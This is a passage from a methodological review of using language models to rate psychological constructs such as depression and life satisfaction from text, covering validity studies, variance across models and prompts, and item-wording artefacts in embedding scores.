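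Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, prompted Llama 3.1 70B, without training it, to rate psychological distance in 455,379 messages from 3,727 clients of a text-based therapy service. Psychological distance is the degree to which a person describes a problem as if from outside. In theory, people who manage more distance should have fewer symptoms. The clients' combined scores on the PHQ-8 and an anxiety questionnaire weakly supported this prediction. Differences between clients in distance explained about 3 per cent of the variation in symptoms (a standardised coefficient of −0.21), and the coefficient for changes within the same client was −0.06. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave inconsistent results.

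This is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted, since a theory predicted the relationship before it was tested. Abdou and colleagues also found that symptoms were lower when therapists encouraged clients to step back from their problems, but were unrelated to how distanced the therapists' own language was. A model that only gave high scores to calm, abstract prose would have been unlikely to produce that difference. There is still a simpler explanation for the result from clients' messages. The model gave lower distance scores to messages with more words for negative emotion, so it may have scored distress itself as a lack of distance, which would also produce a correlation with symptoms.

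The largest correlation with a depression questionnaire comes from a trained model. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used people's first week of conversation with Ash, an AI mental-health app, to predict their scores on the PHQ-9, which they had answered before their first conversation. The PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8 and runs from 0 to 27. The team adapted Qwen 3.5 27B to output a score and trained it on 3,111 users who had answered the questionnaire, plus 2,413 who had not and whose scores other models had estimated. For 422 users kept out of training, the predictions correlated .67 with the questionnaire, with an AUC of 0.88 at the usual threshold of 10.

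The average error was about 4 points, and errors were largest at the extremes because the model pulled its estimates towards the middle. It placed 51 of the 127 users with severe depression by their own answers in the severe range, and one of the 29 with minimal symptoms in the minimal range. Clinicians generally consider a change of 5 points meaningful. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes Ash, acknowledge that an error of 4 is therefore too large for following one person from month to month.

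It is hard to tell how much of the .67 comes from the users' own descriptions of their mood. Tieleman and colleagues cite research showing that many models trained on a popular set of depression interviews owed their accuracy to the interviewer's scripted questions. Their own model read Ash's replies along with the users' messages, so if Ash responds differently to someone in crisis, the model could infer scores from those replies. They also cite a model trained on the Facebook posts of White Americans, whose predictions correlated .39 with depression scores for White users and .13 for Black users. A comparison with a prompted model on the same 422 users would have helped. The team prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate PHQ-9 scores, but only to create extra training data, and it doesn't report how accurate those estimates were.

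### Life satisfaction and happiness

Research on wellbeing produced even higher correlations before ChatGPT existed. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), Kjell, Sikström and colleagues asked 608 Americans, "Overall in your life, are you satisfied or not?" and a similar question about harmony. People answered each question with ten words and again with a longer text, then filled in a five-item rating scale on each subject. The team converted the answers into numbers with BERT, an early language model, and trained a regression to predict the ratings. For people whose answers were not used in training, the predictions correlated .80 with the life satisfaction ratings and .85 with the harmony ratings.

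Kjell and colleagues say this agreement approaches the theoretical limit, which they take to be the reliability of the rating scales, between .71 and .84. The usual limit is the square root of the reliability, here about .84 to .92, but the agreement is high by either standard.

This result is weaker evidence about ordinary language, because the participants had been writing about exactly what the scales measure. Someone who writes "I'm very satisfied" has already given a self-report, which the model only has to convert into a number. The model also distinguished satisfaction from harmony less well than the scales did. People's ratings of the two correlated .85, whereas the predicted scores correlated .96. The texts did contain some of the missing information, since a model trained specifically on the difference between the two ratings could predict that difference with a correlation of .34.

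Direct questions also work without training. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) used answers from 145 people to questions such as whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks. They scored each answer by its position on a line between two poles of meaning, such as words like "happy" and words like "sad". (Other versions took the poles from the wording of depression questionnaires, which raises a separate problem.) When people chose words from a list, the happy–sad scores correlated .87 with a depression questionnaire, after correction for the questionnaire's unreliability. When people wrote a paragraph, the correlation was .13 if the paragraph was scored as a whole and .50 if each sentence was scored and the scores averaged.

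Choosing words from a list is close to filling in a questionnaire, so the .87 is the least informative of these figures. A simple program that counts positive and negative words did about as well as Luongo and colleagues' method on the word and phrase formats, so high agreement on those formats may require only a measure of how negative the answer sounds.

Agreement is generally lower when people write about something other than what the questionnaire measures. In *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017) trained a model on Facebook status updates, and its predictions correlated .36 with users' self-reported life satisfaction. The users had not written these updates to answer a question about their satisfaction, and the same would be true of chatbot logs used to estimate wellbeing.

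A study of Japanese office workers is more encouraging and unusually well designed. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) had employees write roughly three lines a day on any subject and rate their happiness that day from 0 to 10. The team trained one model on 1,725 entries from an advertising company and prompted a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B, without examples, to estimate the writer's happiness. Both models then scored 652 entries that 11 employees of an electronics manufacturer had written over six months.

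Hayashi and colleagues correlated scores and ratings separately for each employee, so a person who always writes cheerfully or always gives high ratings can't inflate the result. The prompted model's correlations ranged from −.05 to .81 with a median of .64, and the trained model's from −.06 to .65 with a median of .57. The correlations near zero came from an employee who often opened entries with a phrase like "A nice day that", whatever rating followed. Scores could also track changes in the ratings without matching their level. For one employee, the prompted model was off by an average of 4.4 points out of 10.

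A small, untrained model can track many people's moods from short notes that don't have to mention mood. But the notes were diary entries that people wrote for the same study and at the same time as they rated their day, which probably made the notes and ratings match more closely.

Other researchers use models to predict life satisfaction from a survey respondent's background, without any of the person's own words. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues did this for 64 countries in *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025) and concluded that the predictions are no substitute for asking people. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) does the same with six newer models. These studies test models' generalizations about kinds of people rather than their scoring of what someone has written.

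### Near-perfect repeatability and almost no agreement

The lowest correlations come from outside psychology. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used responses to a European Commission public consultation on regulating AI, from the 348 organisations and individuals who both answered survey questions and submitted a free text. A large Qwen model was prompted to score each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability (being able to find out why an AI system reached a decision). The survey had asked about the same three subjects on the same scale.

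Five runs of the model agreed almost perfectly, with ICCs above .99. These are the correlations between the model's scores and the respondents' own answers:

| Model's score for the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | .03 | −.02 | .01 |
| Rights | .13 | .18 | .16 |
| Explainability | .07 | .07 | .10 |

With 348 respondents, the .03 correlation for safety has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −.08 to .13, so sampling error does not explain why it is so low. The discriminant evidence is no better, because the model's rights score correlated nearly as strongly with respondents' answers about explainability (.16) as with their answers about rights (.18).

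The wording is part of the explanation. The prompt asked, "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. A lobby group can write pages about safety because the consultation invites it to, while a worried citizen can write a single sentence. The setting matters too. Compared with other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their public submissions than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. In an organisation, different people may have completed the survey and written the submission.

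Therapy clients don't have a press office shaping what they say, so correlations this low shouldn't be expected every time a model scores a transcript. But how much a text talks about depression can also differ from how depressed its writer feels, and an ICC of .99 would not reveal that difference.

### When the text and the person disagree

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina reasonably decline to treat the survey as the truth. A gap between a text score and a questionnaire may mean that the text score is invalid or that the questionnaire is the weaker measure. People misremember the past two weeks, answer carelessly, or say what they think the reader wants to hear. In Hayashi and colleagues' study, one employee rated each of 18 days an 8, while the models' estimates varied. The models may have been responding to irrelevant details, or the employee may have stopped thinking about the question.

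Random error in questionnaires is too small to explain most of the gaps. The patients' alliance questionnaire in Eberhardt and colleagues' study had an alpha of .86. If that is its reliability, even a perfect measure of alliance would correlate with it at .93, and correcting for this raises the model's correlation only from .38 to .41. Self-report could explain the rest only if its errors were systematic, with some people consistently giving ratings that are too high and others giving ratings that are too low.

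Tieleman and colleagues offer some evidence that questionnaire answers can be inaccurate. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read 750 users' conversations alongside their PHQ-9 answers and look for passages that supported or contradicted the scores. It classified 10 per cent of all scores, and 33 per cent of those in the minimal range, as contradicted. About 7 per cent of users gave the same answer to all nine questions, and some of them surely clicked through without reading.

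The audit can't show how many, because the auditor was another language model reading the same kind of text. If models tend to mistake talk about problems for symptoms, an auditing model would object most often to low scores, which is roughly what happened. The questionnaire also covered the two weeks before the first conversation, and some users may have got worse since. Identical answers are also ambiguous, since someone with no symptoms should answer "not at all" nine times.

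How far anyone can overrule a person's own answers depends on the construct. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of her own life, so she can report it carelessly, but it makes little sense to say that she is wrong about it and a model is right. For a diagnosis of depression, a clinician who interviews her may reasonably conclude that she has underplayed her symptoms. Data from a wristband could correct her estimate of how many hours she sleeps. The alliance is a difficult case because researchers have not settled whether it is an experience or a visible property of the sessions, as the disagreement over observer ratings showed.

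Where an outside check is possible, the most useful evidence is a third measure that depends on neither the text nor the questionnaire. Suppose clinicians interview a group of app users without seeing either score. Their severity ratings correlate .60 with the questionnaire and .45 with the text score, and the questionnaire and the text score correlate .67 with each other. The correlation between the text score and the interview, holding the questionnaire constant, is then

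(.45 − .60 × .67) / √((1 − .60²)(1 − .67²)) = .08.

The text score would add almost nothing to what people had already reported. If the .60 and the .45 were swapped, the questionnaire would add almost nothing to the text score. Kjell and colleagues call for tests of this sort against behaviour and biological markers, and they cite an earlier study that favours text. In that study, scores from people's descriptions of harmony in their lives correlated .18 with how cooperatively they behaved, while their answers on the harmony rating scale showed no significant correlation. The effect is small and concerns a single behaviour, but this is the right kind of comparison.

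A model trained on questionnaire scores gives weak evidence about whether it or the questionnaire is right when they disagree. Training can average out random carelessness, because one user's slips are unrelated to another's, so the model's estimates might in principle be more accurate than a single hasty questionnaire. But if depressed men, for example, consistently play down their symptoms on the PHQ-9, the model learns to underestimate those symptoms. Prompted models don't learn this bias from the questionnaire, though they may have others.

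Cheaper tests are also possible. Tieleman and colleagues could ask the users whose scores the auditor disputed to answer the PHQ-9 again a few days later, along with a comparison group whose scores it accepted. If the disputed scores came from careless clicking, the new answers should move towards the text score more than the comparison group's do. To test the alliance ratings, a clinic could tell a random half of its clients that their therapist will never see the form. If those clients gave lower ratings, closer to the model's, that would suggest that politeness had been distorting the questionnaire answers. But if the client with the mood diary circled a 2 once she knew her answer was private, it would be even further from the model's 5, which would suggest that she had been too polite in the session itself.

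## Experiments that keep the text fixed and change the model or prompt

A model gave the session with the mood diary a 5. Another model, or the same one with a reworded prompt, might have given it a 3. Comparing one set of scores with people's answers can't show how likely that is, but having many LLM raters score the same texts can. An LLM rater is a language model plus its prompt, its answer format, the text it receives and the rule that turns its answers into a score. Changing any of these produces a new rater.

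### Dividing up the variance

The usual way to analyse such an experiment is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972. Every rater scores every person, and the researcher then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the people, how much from the raters, and how much from particular combinations of the two. Suppose three raters estimate a depression total for the same three people:

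| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Carla | 10 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The people differ from one another, and so do the raters. Rater 3 scores 4 points above the overall average of 10, and Rater 1 scores 4 points below it. If nothing else were going on, Rater 3 would give Ben his own average plus 4, which is 14, and would give Carla 18. Instead Ben gets 17 and Carla 15. These departures are the interaction between person and rater, and here they are large enough for Rater 3 to put Ben above Carla when the other two do the opposite. (With one score per cell, the interaction can't be separated from random noise.)

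The estimated variances are 13 for people, 13 for raters and 9 for the interaction, or 37, 37 and 26 per cent of the total. How much of this counts as error depends on how the scores are used. A researcher who wants to correlate the scores with something else needs only the ranking, so the raters' offsets don't count as error, and the generalizability coefficient for one rater is 13 / (13 + 9) = 0.59. A clinic that refers everyone with a score of 10 or more has to count the offsets too, because Rater 1 would refer only Carla while Rater 3 would refer all three people. This gives a dependability coefficient of 13 / (13 + 13 + 9) = 0.37.

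Repeating runs with the same model and prompt improves reliability only a little, because a model's errors on a particular text tend to recur. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, five runs of one model with one prompt agreed at .93, but the generalizability coefficient was only .74 once other acceptable models and prompts counted as possible raters. Averaging five runs raised the coefficient to .78, while averaging four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raised it to .88. The tutorial excludes paraphrases that add a criterion from such comparisons, because they are different instruments and their disagreement with the original prompt is weak evidence about reliability.

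### 880 raters and 189 interviews

Baihan Lin's October 2026 study is the largest experiment of this kind on a psychological questionnaire. It used recordings of 189 adults talking to an animated interviewer that a person controlled from another room. The adults had filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 57 of them (30 per cent) scored 10 or more.

Lin had 11 open models estimate participants' questionnaire answers. Each prompt used one of five instructions: complete the questionnaire for the participant, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported, answer as the participant would, or use every cue, including tone and avoidance. Models answered with the digits 0 to 3, the letters A to D, or the same letters in reverse order. They read either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. Lin scored each answer as the most likely option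 or as an average weighted by the model's probabilities, and also had models estimate the total directly instead of symptom by symptom. Combining these choices gives 880 raters.

For the 330 raters that summed probability-weighted symptom ratings, the variance divided up as follows:

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0 |
| Combination of model and answer format | 15.8 |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5 |
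| Combination of person and model | 8.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 7.7 |
| Answer format | 5.9 |
| Combination of model and wording | 4.2 |
| Everything else | 17.8 |

The choice of model explained almost three times as much variance as stable differences between people. Even when every component that involves a person is counted together, they account for 31 per cent of the variance, and the rater alone accounts for the other 69. A single randomly chosen rater had a dependability of 0.11. Its generalizability coefficient, which ignores constant offsets between raters, was still only 0.37 with both views of the conversation averaged. Averaging over all the models, wordings and formats raised dependability to 0.55 and the generalizability coefficient to 0.85. A large panel would therefore rank people fairly consistently, but the level of its scores would still depend heavily on which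 raters were included.

These percentages depend on which raters Lin included, and the grid was deliberately broad. One billion-parameter model flagged 99 per cent of people in its median set-up, so no sensible clinic would use it. Three of the five instructions also change the rule for judging, which makes them different instruments by the tutorial's standard. But even with one neutral wording, one format and one view of the conversation, model choice explained 3.0 times as much variance as differences between people did. In 86 further interviews, which Lin analysed using code finalised beforehand, models accounted for 26.2 per cent of the variance and people for 13.0 per cent.

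### Good rankings and different decisions

Of the 880 raters, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70, a common standard for a useful screening test. Two raters drawn at random from these 540 disagreed 40 per cent of the time about whether to flag a given person.

This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a rater adds 5 points to everyone, the order stays the same, but everyone who would have scored between 5 and 9 now reaches the threshold of 10. The two models compared earlier show what this can do to 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive by their own answers:

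| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Flagged among the 30 who screen positive | 16 | 29 |
| Flagged among the other 70 | 8 | 51 |

One model fails to flag almost half of the people it should, and the other flags most of the people it shouldn't. Near the middle of the range, raters flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of average over-rating. This offset predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the number flagged, though part of that relationship is automatic because both figures summarise the same scores.

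If one rater flags 24 people and another flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56, even if they rank everyone identically. Lin calculated that differences in the number of people flagged made 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement unavoidable. To remove this effect, he had each rater flag the same number of its highest scorers. Disagreement fell to 18 per cent, but swapping one rater for another would still replace 30 per cent of the names on a referral list. Resetting the threshold with local questionnaire answers can correct the length of the list, but it can't change how a rater ranks people.

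Stricter selection reduces disagreement somewhat. The 75 raters whose sensitivity and specificity were also at least 0.70 disagreed on only 12 per cent of decisions, but a clinic would have to collect questionnaires to identify them. The 44 raters that Lin selected on grounds a clinician could defend without seeing any results, such as a plain instruction and answers in digits, disagreed on 31 per cent.

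### Small changes to the prompt

Lin also compared pairs of raters that differed in a single choice. These are the median percentages of people about whom the two raters made different decisions:

| Choice changed | At the threshold of 10 | Selecting equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35 | 25 |
| One overall rating instead of a sum of symptoms | 24 | 15 |
| Unmentioned symptoms count as absent | 21 | 14 |
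| Answer letters reversed | 20 | 21 |
| Digits instead of letters | 13 | 15 |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11 | 17 |
| "Experienced psychiatrist" in the prompt | 7 | 8 |

Some of these changes should affect scores. If nobody in an interview mentions appetite, a rule that counts appetite problems as absent will produce lower scores than one that lets the model estimate them. The instruction to count unmentioned problems as absent lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points.

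Reversing the answer letters should not have changed the results, because the interview and the symptoms were identical. In one version A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and the other version reversed this order. The median share flagged nevertheless moved by 21 percentage points, and in one model by 85. The reversal also changed the ranking, since selections of equal size from the two versions differed as much as decisions at the threshold did. Small models may favour certain letters regardless of what they mean. Digits gave better rankings than letters (a median AUC of 0.78 against 0.71, or 0.66 with the letters reversed), so this problem is partly avoidable.

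Prompt effects also occur in much stronger models. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (Anglin, Milan and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 prompts per construct, each made by randomly combining different versions of the parts of a codebook. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 used them to decide whether young women's writing about difficult experiences expressed negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world. Agreement with trained coders was measured by F1, which combines the share of the coders' positive cases that the model finds with the share of the model's positive answers that the coders agree with. Its maximum is 1. The worst and best prompts, chosen on one set of texts, gave GPT-5.4 F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.83 on another set. The range was only 0.81 to 0.87 when GPT-5.4 judged whether the writer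 had found something positive in a bad experience.

Most of the instructions shifted GPT-5.4's threshold for giving a positive answer. For example, one instruction explained that negative remarks about particular people don't count. Prompts that included it had 13 percentage points lower recall (the share of the coders' cases that the model found) but 11 points higher precision (the share of the model's positive answers that the coders agreed with). Anglin and colleagues tested 71 components across three constructs, and only three improved both recall and precision, by just one point. Adding worked examples to a bad prompt helped more, raising its F1 from 0.55 to 0.81.

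### Depression, trauma and a general impression

A rater could also rank people well without measuring depression specifically. Lin compared the scores with the same people's answers to a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress. Only 4 per cent of raters produced scores that correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with the trauma questionnaire. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, most raters therefore did not show discriminant validity.

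The interviews were poorly suited to testing this, however, because the depression and trauma questionnaires correlated 0.84. Even a perfect measure of depression would have correlated strongly with trauma symptoms. The results for people below the depression threshold are more informative. Among people with the same PHQ-8 score, raters more often flagged those with more trauma symptoms, with a partial correlation of 0.36 in the original interviews and 0.23 in the new ones. The raters may have been responding to distress in general, although people with trauma symptoms may also under-report depression.

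A general impression could also explain why Cronbach's alpha was unrelated to AUC across all raters. If a model scores all eight symptoms from one impression of a person, alpha will be high whether the impression is right or wrong. Among raters that used the same model, the median correlation between alpha and AUC was 0.51, so alpha may help in choosing a prompt but not in choosing a model.

These differences can also change research findings. Women and men in the study differed by only 0.20 of a standard deviation in self-reported depression, which was not statistically significant. But 14 per cent of raters produced a nominally significant difference, and 16 per cent reversed the direction of the self-reported difference. A researcher who used only one rater could not have known whether it was one of these.

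### Essays marked by 12 hosted models

Lin used small models, but offsets also occur in larger ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen mark 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each. They used the official rubric, which gives up to 200 points for each of five skills.

On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between .47 and .56, but their average marks differed widely. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human average and the harshest 189 points below it, a span of 219 on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on the marks of one of the harsher models. On a second set of essays, in English, the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while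 two trained people differed by about 1 per cent.

Marking an essay resembles scoring a therapy transcript. In both tasks, the model reads a long text, applies a written rubric to several attributes, and places the text on an arbitrary scale. Nothing in an essay shows whether solid work should get 600 or 700, just as nothing in a transcript shows what separates a 3 from a 4 on an alliance item. Findings about offsets in essay marking are therefore likely to apply to transcripts, though the size of the offsets may differ.

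The correlations from essay marking are less likely to carry over to scoring depression from transcripts. A marker judges the essay itself, whereas a transcript is only indirect evidence of how a client feels. A depression score can also be wrong when compared with the client's self-report, and essay marks have no equivalent check. In Sunkavalli's study, model choice explained 16.7 per cent of the variance in marks, 0.28 times as much as the essays and their topics, while the ratio in Lin's study was 3.0. Sunkavalli's stronger models may explain part of this difference, but he also chose essays that covered a wide range of quality, and a weak essay is probably easier to spot than a depressed person who talks about other things.

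The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change | Shift in average mark | Correlation with human marks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51, .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51, .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55, .56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47, .50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | .50, .53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average fall by 133 points with no change in its pupils' writing, even though the newer model correlated slightly better with human markers. Sunkavalli had predicted that marks would shift while agreement stayed flat. Correlations did stay nearly flat, but he had specified weighted kappa as the measure of agreement. Weighted kappa is partly sensitive to offsets, and it changed clearly in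 four of the five pairs.

A uniform shift like this changes a scale's zero point but not what the scale measures. Construct drift would mean that the newer model was marking essays on different qualities, and there are some signs of this. The gap between two versions' marks varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on which versions were compared. Noise from repeated marking would account for only about 35 points on average. Some of the remaining variation may arise because one version used a narrower range of marks. To test for drift directly, a researcher would have to check whether the marks' correlations with other variables changed between versions.

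Sunkavalli ran all the models through one Amazon service, so he couldn't separate changes in a model from changes in the software around it. He also compared versions with different names. If a provider changed a model without renaming it, the change could be smaller but would be harder to notice. One of the models became unavailable to him during the study.

### Larger and newer models

Lin could only use models with at most 21 billion parameters because the interviews could not leave his computer. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Frontier models that reason might do better, as Lin acknowledges.

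Larger models ranked people better in his data (size and AUC correlated at 0.82), but even the most accurate, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged anywhere from 1 to 82 per cent of people depending on the prompt and scoring. The results on offsets are more encouraging in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, which compares models' and researchers' ratings of symptom severity in interviews. It reports both a correlation, which ignores offsets, and an ICC, which was generally lower. The correlation was .51 and the ICC only .18 for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with .80 and .74 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the larger model came close to the researchers' scores as well as their ranking. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, three hosted models also had similar ICCs with psychiatrists, between .82 and .87.

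The opposite happened in *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026), where five models rated 49 therapy transcripts that a supervisor had already rated. Their rank correlations with the supervisor's ratings were between .53 and .61. But on a measure of how faithfully therapists followed acceptance and commitment therapy, GPT-4o mini was off by 6 points on average, GPT-5.2 by 22 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 26. For empathy, all five were off by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points. These averages don't show whether the models scored too high or too low, so the gap might come from a different spread of scores as well as from an offset. Either way, the newer models were no safer to use with a fixed cutoff score.

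The difference may arise because the psychosis interviews covered the symptoms that the models had to rate, whereas fidelity to a school of therapy requires an overall judgment with no obvious zero point. This explanation fits the results so far, but these studies were not designed to test it.

More reasoning does not seem to help. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5's ratings of clinicians' communication correlated .77 with the average of human ratings when the model was set to reason a little and .75 when it was set to reason a lot. Anglin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit in a small test. When they asked GPT-5.4 to explain what it noticed before answering, their worst prompt did slightly worse (0.51 instead of 0.55).

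Repeatability is also a poor guide to validity in recent models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models that judge other models' answers, including the leading ones of April 2026. Two judges in commercial use had test-retest reliabilities above 0.95 but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. None of these studies varies models, wordings and formats together on interviews with people who also answered the questionnaire, so the size of Lin's effect in frontier models remains unknown.

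### Disagreement among people

No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts either, so it is hard to say whether 40 per cent is worse than human disagreement. The nearest comparison is *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, watched videos of three acted psychiatric interviews and marked 100 symptoms and signs as present, absent or not assessable. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on about 35 per cent of items, and individual accuracy against an expert panel ranged from 0.36 to 0.89.

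Ten models rated the transcripts. With the official symptom definitions in the prompt, their accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, and the best two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly better than the average clinician (0.68). The definitions helped those two a little but lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.62 and of a Qwen model from 0.66 to 0.53. So a change meant to bring the prompt closer to the established instrument did not reliably improve accuracy. There were only three interviews, all acted, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the clinicians also varied widely.

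Some researchers argue that disagreement among raters mostly reveals unclear texts and instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer yes-or-no questions about political texts from 14 published studies. The three researchers also answered the questions themselves, without discussing them. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, two randomly drawn models gave different answers about 8 per cent of the time on texts where the researchers were unanimous, and 25 per cent of the time on texts that divided them. In one of the other studies, a clearer codebook raised the researchers' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 (on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and helped most of the recent models too.

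Ambiguous interviews explain only part of Lin's results. If they were the main problem, raters should have agreed about people with few symptoms. But at the threshold of 10 they disagreed about these people as much as about anyone, and the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 flagged people with PHQ-8 scores of 4 or less 35 per cent of the time on average. An offset produces this pattern even when the interview is clear. When every rater selected the same number of people, the chance of a different decision was only 9 per cent for people with few symptoms but 27 per cent for those scoring 10 to 14. Ambiguity is a plausible cause of the higher figure, since an interview can leave it unclear whether someone is moderately depressed.

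Psychiatrists could show whether the disagreement comes from the transcripts or the models by reading the same 189 transcripts and each choosing the 57 people they considered most depressed. If two psychiatrists also disagreed about 18 per cent of people, the transcripts would probably be the cause. A much lower figure would suggest that the models were.

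## Tests of whether item wording produces the result

The PHQ-8 and the PCL-C, a 17-item questionnaire on post-traumatic stress, each have an item about trouble falling or staying asleep, though the PHQ-8 item also includes sleeping too much. Suppose a program scores interviews by comparing what people say with the text of each item. A father who describes his nights with a newborn gets a high score on both items, and so does a night-shift nurse who sleeps well but talks a lot about blackout curtains. Someone who talks only about football gets a low score on both. Across many interviews the two items will correlate strongly, even if everyone in the sample sleeps well, because both scores depend on how much people talk about sleep. A researcher might mistake this for evidence that the sleep problems of depression and trauma go together.

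Correlations between items are a standard source of validity evidence because psychologists assume that they come from the people who answered. When a program compares speech with item texts, some or all of the pattern of correlations may come from the texts instead.

### From item texts to correlations

Programs of this kind use an embedding model, a language model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train these models so that sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026, *semanticfa*). Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are. It is close to 1 for sentences that mean nearly the same thing and lower for unrelated ones. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the similarity is 0.90 for the questionnaires' two sleep items, 0.73 for their items on concentration, and 0.64 for their items on loss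 of interest.

Baihan Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, derives the correlations to expect from the item texts alone. Let **e** be the embedding of a stretch of speech. Let A be a table with one column for each item, containing that item's embedding scaled to length 1. The item scores are

p = A′e

where A′ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and p is the list of scores, one per item. Each score is found by multiplying the numbers in e by the matching numbers in the item's embedding and adding up the results.

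Different people say different things, so e varies. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of e, which records how much each number in e varies across speakers and which numbers vary together. The covariance matrix of the item scores is then

Cov(p) = A′ΣA.

Now suppose that speech varies equally in all directions, meaning that every number in e has the same variance σ² and no two of them are correlated. Then Σ is σ²I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and

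Cov(p) = σ²A′A.

A′A is the table of cosine similarities between the items. All the scores have the same variance, so the correlation between any two scores equals the similarity of the two item texts. Lin calls this pattern of correlations the wording null, and it contains no information about anyone's symptoms.

A case with three items shows how this happens. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but here two are enough, one for talk about sleep and one for talk about danger. Let the depression sleep item be (1, 0), the trauma sleep item (0.96, 0.28) and a trauma item about being jumpy (0, 1). Four people each talk about the two subjects more than average (1) or less than average (−1):

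| Speaker | Talk about sleep | Talk about danger | Depression: sleep | Trauma: sleep | Trauma: jumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.68 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.68 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.24 | −1 |

Speaker 1's score on the trauma sleep item is 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 1 = 1.24. Across the four speakers, the sleep items correlate .96, the trauma sleep item correlates .28 with the jumpy item, and the depression sleep item doesn't correlate with the jumpy item. These correlations equal the similarities between the item texts. Four other speakers with completely different symptoms would produce the same table if they talked about the same subjects.

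Real speech does not vary equally in all directions, so the wording null is a baseline for comparison rather than an exact prediction. If these people differed twice as much in how they talked about sleep as in how they talked about danger, the first two correlations would be .99 and .14.

If people's symptoms do affect what they say, the scores reflect both the symptoms and the item wording. In Lin's model, the covariance of the scores is g²MRM + σ²M, where M is A′A, R is the true correlations between symptoms, and g is how strongly the symptoms come through in speech. When g is small, the second term dominates and the scores mostly reproduce the wording. Lin's correction, called whitening, rescales the scores so that every correlation would be zero if the wording null were true. Any correlation that remains is a sign of some other influence, though not necessarily a psychological one, and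 is a distorted version of R.

Lin also simulated 200 samples of 189 people whose speech had nothing to do with their symptoms. He assumed that the true correlations between symptoms partly followed similarities in item wording, as correlations in surveys usually do. The pattern of correlations between the language scores correlated 0.47 with the true pattern. After whitening, the correlation fell to 0.01. A researcher who skipped whitening could have reported the 0.47 as evidence of validity.

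### Tests on 189 and 86 interviews

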